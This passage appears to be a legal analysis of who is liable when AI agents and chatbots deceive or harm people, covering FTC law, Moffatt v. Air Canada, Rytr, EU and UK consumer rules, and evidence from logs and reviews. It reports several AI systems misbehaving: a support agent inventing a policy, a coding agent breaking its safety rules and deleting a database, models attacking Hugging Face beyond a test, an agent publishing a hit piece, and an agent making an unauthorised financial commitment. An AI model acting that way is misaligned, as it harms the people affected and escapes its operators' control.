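When a product injures someone, the maker's state of mind can still determine how much the maker pays. American courts may add *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant and deter others. A California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to a boy severely burned in a Pinto, two years before an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide over the same model. The judge cut the sum to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's own crash tests had shown the danger, and its managers had decided against fixes that cost a few dollars a car.

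California now requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. For a company, that state of mind must belong to an officer, director or managing agent. Suppose the heating company's directors saw the figure of 40 floods a winter and rejected a minimum temperature because it would reduce the advertised savings. Disregarding a danger to customers in general can be enough, even if the directors could not know whose pipes would burst. General knowledge is weak evidence in a prosecution for a knowing falsehood, but here it can cost a company a lot in punitive damages.

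Megan Garcia's complaint alleged that Character.AI's founders had worked at Google, which refused in 2021 to release their earlier chatbot, citing its safety policies. It also alleged that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a system's words. A claim for defective design does not need these allegations. But Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so they could have mattered a good deal if the case had gone to trial.

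A company that never tests its product may avoid punitive damages because its directors don't know about the product's defects. It still has to compensate the people the product injures, so it gains less from ignorance than it would if all liability required knowledge.

German courts do not award punitive damages. English courts rarely do, but one of their exceptions could help the trader. In *Cassell v Broome* (1972), the House of Lords upheld such an award against a publisher that went ahead with a libellous book because it expected to profit. If the profile firm's directors knew that its insolvency notices were probably false and calculated that paying the occasional victim was cheaper than checking the register, the trader could claim more than his loss.

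## Consumer law and automated promises

Consumer law, unlike product liability, can help a customer who buys a ticket because a chatbot promised a refund that the seller does not give. It seldom matters whether anyone at the seller knew what the chatbot had promised.

Suppose the profile firm sells subscriptions to homeowners who want to check a builder before hiring one. An AI agent answers their questions, and it tells 300 of them that they can cancel within 30 days for a full refund. The firm gives no refunds, and nobody there has read the agent's answers.

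### Deceiving without meaning to

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, sets out what the agency must prove to show deception:

- the business made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice
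- this was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances
- it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

The refund promise meets this test because people are more willing to subscribe if they think they can get their money back. The FTC does not have to find a customer who was deceived or show that the firm meant to deceive anyone. A good motive is no defence either, according to Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*.

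Leaving out intent makes sense because a customer loses the same amount of money whether the company made a mistake or lied. The rule is also less harsh than it sounds, because the FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop.

The firm might point to a line under the chat window warning that AI can make mistakes. Sayyed explains that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate and that fine print does not cure a prominent contrary impression. The warning under the chat window is easier to see, but it is a weak defense when the agent has made a specific promise about refunds. The firm put the agent there to answer questions like these, and a customer cannot tell which answers are wrong.

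In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. Sayyed approves of a footnote that distinguishes deliberate steering from *hallucinations*, false statements that result from the technology's limits. The distinction is sound if the claim at issue is that the developer aims for accuracy, because a developer that tries and fails has not misdescribed its aim. The distinction would not help the profile firm, whose agent misstated the firm's own terms.

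### Unfairness

A business can also break section 5 without making a false statement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* quotes the statutory test for an unfair practice, which must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

In 2016 a federal judge found that Amazon had acted unfairly by charging parents for things their children bought inside apps. The software had let children spend money without asking for a password. An AI agent that upgrades subscriptions without asking would raise the same problem. If it charged 10,000 people $15 each, the charges would total $150,000. Customers who learned about the charge only from their bank statements could not have avoided it. Automatic upgrades may be convenient for some customers, but a confirmation step would preserve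 most of that benefit.

This resembles Hand's comparison of costs and harm in negligence. The firm's knowledge can still matter as evidence, since a firm that has received complaints will find it harder to argue that injury was unlikely.

### Where knowledge returns

The FTC generally has to prove more about a company's state of mind when it wants money as well as an order.

| What the FTC wants | What it must show about knowledge |
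|---|---|
| An order to stop | Nothing |
| Refunds for customers after a company breaks an FTC rule | Nothing |
| Refunds after other unfair or deceptive conduct | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule | Actual knowledge, or "knowledge fairly implied" from objective circumstances, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it |
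| Civil penalties for breaking an order against the company itself | Nothing |

The rules in this table are detailed regulations that the FTC adopts under section 5. One of them, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses from writing reviews in the name of customers who do not exist. If the profile firm tells its agent to "improve our ratings" and the agent posts 40 glowing reviews by invented subscribers, the firm has broken the rule even if nobody there knew about the reviews. The firm would face a penalty only if the FTC could show the necessary knowledge, but at more than $50,000 for each violation, the total could exceed $2 million.

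Knowledge is "fairly implied" if a reasonable person in the company's position would have known the rule and realised that the conduct broke it. The firm would reply that it could not have judged reviews it had never seen. A court could still consider the instruction, and whether anyone noticed that the firm received 40 reviews in a week instead of the usual three. A company that keeps its employees from seeing the agent's output therefore gains less under this standard than under one that requires actual knowledge.

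Managers can be personally liable too. Ferguson explains that an officer must have had "some knowledge of the practices" and must either have taken part in them or had authority to control them. Some courts require knowledge only when they order the officer to pay money, and they accept reckless indifference to the truth or deliberate ignorance in place of actual knowledge.

The word "practices" matters for automated systems because a person can know of a practice without knowing of each instance. If the profile firm's head of customer service knows that the agent keeps inventing refund terms, she knows of the practice, even if she has read none of the 300 answers. That general knowledge may be enough to make her liable to pay, though it is usually too little for a crime that requires knowing a statement is false.

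### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers cannot sue under section 5, because only the FTC enforces it. Many American states have consumer laws that allow private claims, and customers elsewhere can use ordinary private law. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, which stated that the policy did not apply once travel was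 complete.

Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but the airline still refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

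He upheld a claim for *negligent misrepresentation*, a form of negligence in which the claimant loses money by reasonably relying on an untrue or misleading statement.

The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, whereas the trader wrongly called insolvent is not a customer of the profile firm. Moffatt had also reasonably relied on the answer. As Rivers pointed out, customers have no reason to think that one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another, and should not have to check them against each other.

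Moffatt had claimed 880 Canadian dollars. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what it thought Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Two addition errors of $10 each in the decision seem to have left Moffatt $20 short.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In a paper also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms it did not produce. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have been repeating a sentence a person had written.

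The finding of carelessness is the least supported part of the decision, because Rivers did not ask how the airline had tested the chatbot or how often it was wrong. A better-prepared defendant might show that it had tested its agent on thousands of refund questions and corrected every error it found. That evidence could defeat a negligence claim, but the chatbot's answer would still have been deceptive under the FTC's test.

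### Later promises

Few later disputes over chatbot promises have reached a court. In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, the company whose coding agent later deleted PocketOS's database, told customers that a subscription worked on only one device. Cursor had no such policy. The invented rule was plainly material, since some customers cancelled because of it before the company corrected the mistake and apologised.

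In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the developer of a chatbot that had promised to pay a user. The chatbot had given him a wrong answer about a university, then promised him 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong, so he sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and so could not make a binding promise of its own, and it did not treat the promise as the developer's. It also found that the developer had taken reasonable care to warn users and improve accuracy.

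Both tribunals accepted that a chatbot is not a legal person. The British Columbia tribunal concluded from this that the chatbot's words were the airline's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that nobody had made a promise. The different outcomes are reasonable on the facts. Air Canada had set up its chatbot to answer customers' questions about its services, whereas no sensible user would think that a developer had agreed to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a university.

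Reliance will matter more as customers learn to manipulate such systems. In December 2023 a man persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar. He knew the dealer had not meant to offer that price, so he would have had no claim for misrepresentation. A customer who asks an honest question and gets a plausible answer has a much stronger claim.

### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

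The profile firm and Air Canada ran the systems that made the false statements. Knowledge matters much more if a company only supplies a tool that someone else uses to deceive people.

Rytr sold a writing service with more than 40 AI tools, one of which wrote product reviews from a few keywords. A subscriber could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive consumers, because the review tool added details that the user had not provided. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the tool.

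Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, dissented. He pointed out that the complaint did not identify any Rytr review that anyone had published, and that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review and correct the mistakes. He argued that, on the majority's theory, the makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law too. He accepted that a supplier can be liable for a product that also has lawful uses, but only if the supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive.

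Ferguson became FTC chairman in 2025, and that December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. The commissioners recognised three situations in which suppliers had been held liable: when they gave sellers deceptive marketing material, when their product was inherently deceptive, and when they knew or had reason to know of the customer's plans. The complaint had mentioned users who generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the commissioners found nothing to show that Rytr knew of any deception.

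Ferguson was right that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might misuse it, but the thousands of reviews deserved more attention. Few honest customers have that much to review, and a company with "reason to know" should at least look at such an account.

This reasoning also applies less clearly when the tool itself generates the falsehood. If the profile firm rents its support agent from a developer, the developer's model generated the refund promise and the firm never asked for it. Ferguson quotes an earlier FTC decision under which the originator of a false statement is liable if it had "reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". Read literally, this might cover any developer that knows its model makes mistakes. But Ferguson quoted it to show that knowledge is necessary, so he is unlikely to read it that broadly.

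### Ferguson's remarks on agents

On 25 September 2026, two years to the day after his dissent, Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, that AI agents should not be described as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports him saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also suggested that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in security tests that end in hacks, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

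These remarks are consistent with Ferguson's position on Rytr. That case was about customers who might misuse a product, while in Austin he was discussing companies that themselves deploy agents. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, similarly concludes that direction, knowledge, control and conduct matter most to Ferguson.

The comparison with a tool is too simple, because agents do not always follow their instructions. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when companies claimed a system had slipped out of control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. But PocketOS's coding agent broke its written safety rules, although it used only the access available to it. In the July 2026 intrusions, OpenAI told its models to exploit software flaws but does not appear to have told them to attack Hugging Face. The better reason to hold the companies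 responsible is that they chose what the agents could reach.

The remarks are also not law, so a company cannot violate them as it can section 5, an FTC rule or an order against it. If the FTC sues, a court will decide for itself what the statute means. Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails gives companies a good idea of what FTC investigators will ask for, but Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in suggesting that it creates a de facto federal standard for keeping detailed logs. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson had told lawmakers in April that the agency should not oversee AI in general.

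### The inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

Five days after the Austin event, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before the OpenAI incident. According to the Milwaukee Sun, a senior official said the incident had made the investigation more urgent and that the agency planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify.

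METR is a nonprofit research group that OpenAI and Anthropic have used to investigate security incidents independently. It may be more useful to the FTC as a source of evidence than as a target, because section 5 generally does not apply to genuine nonprofits, but the agency can still demand information from them.

The FTC has not accused anyone of breaking the law or said publicly which conduct it is examining. A deception case would need a misleading claim, such as a company telling customers that its agents could not leave a test environment when they could. Brinsa reports that Ferguson also mentioned the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. A case on that basis would concern a company's failure to disclose an escape.

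An unfairness case would not need a false statement. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times and stole the card details of more than 619,000 customers. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit let the FTC treat the company's poor security as unfair, even though criminals had caused the harm. The FTC could argue that a poorly secured sandbox is similar. It would have to show substantial injury to consumers and not just to Hugging Face, which may be difficult if the models took little that belonged to individual users. But it would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, and intent is the element most likely to defeat a criminal case.

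### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading statements that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice show that the trader's state of mind matters little.

In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that it alone could offer rooms at certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this but broke their promise without the agency's knowledge. The court held that a misleading statement is unfair even if the trader took all the care that could be expected.

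In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told one customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period, and the mistake cost him about €18. The court held that one false statement to one customer was enough, even though the company had not meant to mislead him and he could have found the right date himself. Air Canada's argument about its other web page would therefore have failed in the EU too.

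The Directive's general clause is less strict. It covers practices that fall below *professional diligence*, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, and that are likely to distort consumers' decisions. The Directive also blacklists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. A few entries include a purpose. One bans falsely claiming that an offer is about to end "in order to elicit an immediate decision". If an AI agent invented the deadline, a court would have to decide whose purpose counts.

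National laws can require fault for harsher remedies. In Germany, a court needs no proof of fault to order a business to stop misleading consumers, but consumers who claim damages under the unfair competition statute must show intent or negligence.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced rules based on the Directive in April 2025 and kept much of their structure. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority, the main consumer regulator, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The Act also makes many unfair practices crimes:

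| Practice | Civil ban in the EU and UK | Criminal offence in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | Strict | No knowledge needed, but the trader has a due diligence defence |
| Lack of professional diligence | Turns on the trader's conduct, not on knowledge | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Blacklisted practice | Mostly strict, with no need to show an effect on consumers | Usually no knowledge needed, with the same defence |

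A trader is reckless here if it acts without regard to whether it is meeting the standard of professional diligence, even if it had no reason to suspect a problem. A firm that lets an agent negotiate with customers without considering whether that is responsible could therefore be guilty, although it would not be reckless under the ordinary test in English law.

A trader accused of making a misleading statement can use the due diligence defence if it shows that the offence resulted from a mistake, an accident, another person's act or something else beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. Tesco escaped conviction in 1971 under a similar defence by arguing that its store manager was "another person". The profile firm could not argue this about its agent, because software is not a person. It would have to argue that the 300 refund promises were a mistake or an accident,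 and explain what it had done to prevent them.

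## What operators' choices and records prove

The profile firm will need documents if it wants to show that it tried to prevent those 300 refund promises, and so will the trader it wrongly called insolvent. Nobody can usefully cross-examine the agent, so both sides will argue from instructions, settings, test results, emails and logs.

A case against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, suggests which records count. The company used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing-facility care. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth let the program replace doctors, although its policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

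The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's design goals, the savings the company projected, how it evaluated the staff who recommended care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. Some of the documents go back to 2017, two and a half years before the company began using the program, so that the families can see what changed. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The claim is for breach of contract, which does not depend on intent, but the same documents would be even more useful to someone who had to prove intent.

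### Goals, instructions and permissions

The best evidence of an operator's purpose is the written instructions given to the agent, including every later change. Suppose the head of publishing deletes the line "leave out anything you cannot confirm" because too many profiles are coming out short. The dated edit suggests that she thought about unconfirmed claims and chose to publish them. That is some evidence of recklessness, though not of knowledge that any particular claim was false.

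Careful instructions mean little if a company rewards its staff for ignoring them. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a projected stay of 20 days left less than five hours' leeway. A company with such a target would struggle to argue that its program only gave advice.

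The permissions an operator grants are usually better evidence of care than of intent. *Acting with AI* describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His instruction is good evidence that he wanted meetings and not a sponsorship. To decide whether he was careless, a court would also need to know whether he had let the agent make financial commitments and whether he could have set a spending limit.

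The paper suggests four questions that a court could answer from the log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation?

An agent's subgoals are hard to establish reliably, because the log may contain only the agent's own account, and a model can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did. Records of which files the agent opened, what it sent and who approved it are much firmer evidence.

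### Tests and risk assessments

Test results are evidence of what an operator knew at launch. An overall error rate of 0.5% shows only that the operator knew some errors would occur, but a breakdown by type that puts false insolvency notices at 60% is much stronger evidence against anyone who read it.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision about safeguards before they make it, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved it. They think a documented analysis of the risks can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. But the analysis will usually prove that the company was aware of the risk, so it helps only if it also gives a good reason for going ahead.

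Suppose the profile firm records in its assessment that false insolvency claims are a serious risk, and promises to add a register check by March. If the firm builds the check and it misses an unusual case, the assessment is good evidence of care. If the firm launches in April without the check, the assessment helps the trader show that the firm knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. If the firm had honestly but wrongly estimated that the risk was tiny, that would help it against a charge of recklessness, but not necessarily against a negligence claim.

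Writing nothing down is not much safer. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. A company with no written assessment would have nothing to answer them with.

### Review in name only

An operator that stops reviewing its agent's work usually leaves a dated change of settings and some discussion of the reasons. It is respectable to stop because editors found only one mistake in the last 5,000 pages, but not because the rejected pages keep prompting questions from the legal department.

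Some operators keep a person in the process but give them too little time to review anything. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, another American health insurer, had a system called PxDx that checked whether a patient's illness was on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. If it was not, the software marked the claim for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

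Cigna denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Cigna's statement that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap treatments and "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", though whether PxDx uses AI hardly matters to a patient whose claim no doctor considered.

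Patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. State law also reserves such denials for licensed professionals. Cigna argued that its medical directors did decide, by using PxDx. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. He had to assume on these points that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna had acted as they say.

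The ruling did not depend on what any doctor knew about a patient. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file does not learn that the denial is wrong, but does know that there was no real review. Similarly, if the profile firm labels its pages "checked by our editors" while the editors approve 50 of them in ten seconds, the firm knows the label is false even if it does not know that the trader's page is false.

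Records of a nominal review can also be evidence against managers. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. According to estimates in a presentation, this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year of claims Cigna had been paying, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The presentation is strong evidence that the company foresaw the effect on patients, but it does not prove that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, says it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

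Cigna's records have helped it too. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to rebut this, so Drozd held that they could not sue over the use of PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have also said they did not use an algorithm on the disputed claims, and that patients can struggle to prove otherwise.

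In August 2026, lawyers for both sides reported in Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two remaining plaintiffs proposed to file their argument for a class action by 29 October. No court appears to have decided yet whether the allegations are true.

A reviewer needs enough time, the information that would expose a mistake, and authority to reject the output. Rejection rates help show whether the review is real. If 50 of the profile firm's 10,000 monthly pages are false and its editors reject none of them, the editors are probably not checking.

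### The monitoring dilemma

An operator that checks what its agent has published will learn about particular errors and may then have to act. Not checking may be carelessness, or deliberate ignorance if the operator already believed that something was probably wrong and avoided finding out.

Suppose the profile firm reads 600 randomly chosen pages a month, and its reader spots every error. If 0.5% of pages are false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the reader notices only half the errors, the chance falls to 78%.

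On average she will find three false pages, and the firm then has specific knowledge of those three. It can estimate its error rate only roughly, because three errors in 600 pages are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or between 10 and 150 false pages a month. If the true rate is 0.5%, about 47 of the 9,400 unread pages are false, and the firm does not know which ones. The trader's page had a 6% chance of being in the sample.

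If the reader finds no errors, the firm cannot conclude that its pages are accurate, because a system with a 0.5% error rate will pass this test about one month in 20.

A random sample is also a poor way to find a small group of very bad pages. If 24 of the month's 40 insolvency notices are false, a random sample of 600 pages has a 24% chance of missing all of them (0.9976⁶⁰⁰). The firm could compare all 40 notices with the official register in an afternoon. A court considering whether the firm took reasonable care would want to know why it read 600 random pages instead.

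The firm's knowledge after finding three errors also depends on whether it looks for their cause. If two came from a database that mixes up companies with similar names, the firm can list every other page that used the database. It still doesn't know which of those pages are false, but it has a short list and an obvious reason to check it.

How much the firm risks by checking depends on the legal rule:

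| What the rule requires | If the firm checks a sample | If the firm checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Specific knowledge | It knows about three false pages and may be liable if it leaves them up or publishes them again | It knows of no false page, unless a court finds deliberate ignorance |
| Negligence | The checks are evidence of care, unless the firm ignores the results | The lack of checks may itself be careless |
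| No fault (strict liability) | Checking does not affect liability for harm that occurs, but it can prevent some of the harm | The firm pays for harm that it could have prevented |

The dilemma therefore arises mainly where the law requires specific knowledge, and even there the firm can usually protect itself by correcting the three pages. The worst course is to check, find the errors and do nothing, so an operator should decide who will correct mistakes before it starts looking for them.

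Company directors have their own reason to want monitoring. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream manufacturer whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Shareholders in such cases must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness, but directors cannot defend themselves by saying they never asked about the company's most serious risk.

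### Complaints and incidents

Because a complaint can give the firm specific knowledge, its records should show when each one arrived, who read it and what they did.

Complaints are a poor measure of the overall error rate, though. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about whether the other 99,800 denials were correct. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may be far below 90%. A company that saw these figures would still have good reason to re-examine a random sample of the unchallenged denials.

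Keeping a system running after an incident can change how a court sees its operator. The hobbyist whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh described the project as a social experiment and, according to The Decoder, has apologised. Shambaugh writes in a later post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, that the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Leaving it running does not prove that he wanted the agent's first post, but if he had read that post by then, it would be evidence that he accepted the risk of a second.

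He had also switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent was doing. Switching can have innocent reasons, such as price, but it leaves him as the only person who could have recognised the pattern. The main evidence is therefore his configuration files and logs, and he controls them.

Once someone expects a lawsuit, American law requires them to keep relevant records. If they lose any of these that are electronic, a federal court can tell the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable, but only if the person who lost them meant to deprive the other side of their use. That rule does not cover a log that never existed. *Acting with AI* proposes to fill that gap by holding missing logs against whoever was responsible for them. The proposal makes sense for companies that design their own logging, but it would be harsh on a hobbyist who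 used the default settings.

### What lawyers can keep confidential

Companies sometimes send risk assessments through their lawyers in the hope of keeping the assessments out of court. *Legal privilege* protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related protection covers documents prepared for a lawsuit. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The profile firm can withhold its lawyer's opinion on whether the false notices are defamatory, but if asked in court whether it knew that 60% of its notices were wrong, it cannot refuse to answer on the ground that it also told its lawyer.

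Copying a lawyer into an engineer's email does not make the email privileged. After a breach of customer data at the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from a security company that already had a contract with the bank for much the same work. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway.

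A company may also have to give up privilege to use its lawyers' advice as evidence. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that executives thought PxDx might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that the legal department approved it. Such advice can be good evidence that a company honestly believed a practice was lawful. But an American defendant that relies on it must generally disclose what it told the lawyers and what they replied, including any warnings.

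### What contracts and insurance can shift

A contract can determine who finally pays, but it cannot remove the rights of someone who never agreed to it. If the model's developer has promised to cover the profile firm's losses, the trader can still sue the firm, which must then recover the money from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the firm bears the loss. Developers' promises to cover copyright claims often exclude customers who switched off the safety filters, so the firm's settings may also affect whether it is covered.

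A contract cannot shift every kind of responsibility. An operator cannot pay a supplier to take on the operator's criminal guilt. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under German law, no one can exclude liability in advance for their own intentional wrongs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability towards injured people.

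A contract can also change what the parties know, for example by requiring the developer to report serious faults to its customers. The profile firm will then learn about problems it could not have found alone, and if it ignores them, it will have difficulty explaining why.

An operator's knowledge can also affect its insurance coverage. The standard American business liability policy covers some defamation claims, but not if the insured published a statement knowing it was false. It also excludes defamation by companies whose business is publishing, so the profile firm would need a specialist policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI.

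In the UK, a business buying insurance must disclose the important facts that its senior managers know and those that a reasonable search of its information would reveal. A firm that fails to disclose a folder of unread warnings may therefore lose some or all of its cover, even if a court would not treat the warnings as knowledge in the trader's lawsuit.

### Three operators

The same kinds of evidence matter differently for a hobbyist whose agent writes a blog, a firm that publishes 10,000 profiles a month, and a laboratory that tests whether a model can break into computers.

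| Decision | Hobbyist | Publishing firm | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and instructions | "Do not back down" suggests that he expected arguments, not that he wanted false accusations | Deleting an instruction to confirm claims suggests recklessness | An order to attack test targets proves intent to enter those targets, not a stranger's computers |
| Permissions | Letting the agent post about named people without approval may be careless | Letting it publish insolvency notices directly needs a good reason | Network settings and approvals show who allowed any route to the internet |
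| Testing | He may have no test records, which makes awareness harder to prove but does not excuse carelessness | Error rates for each type of claim matter more than the average | Earlier escapes make the next one easier to foresee |
| Review | He can read every post that names someone | Time per page and rejection rates show whether editors really check | Nobody can approve thousands of rapid actions one by one, so alarms and a means of stopping the test matter more |
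| Monitoring | A regular look at the blog may be enough | Checks of high-risk pages, plus a random sample | Alerts for traffic leaving the test environment, and someone on duty to act on them |
| Complaints | A public objection gives him specific knowledge once he reads it | A dated letter with a register extract is strong evidence | A report from an outside company may be the first sign of an intrusion |
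| Continuing after an incident | Leaving the settings unchanged suggests that he accepted the risk of another attack | Repeating a disputed claim is worse than making a new mistake | Repeating the test without fixing the containment would support a finding of recklessness |
| Contracts and insurance | Home insurance may not cover defamation | A specialist policy may pay, but probably not for a known falsehood | Suppliers may share the cost, but the company whose computers the model entered can still sue |
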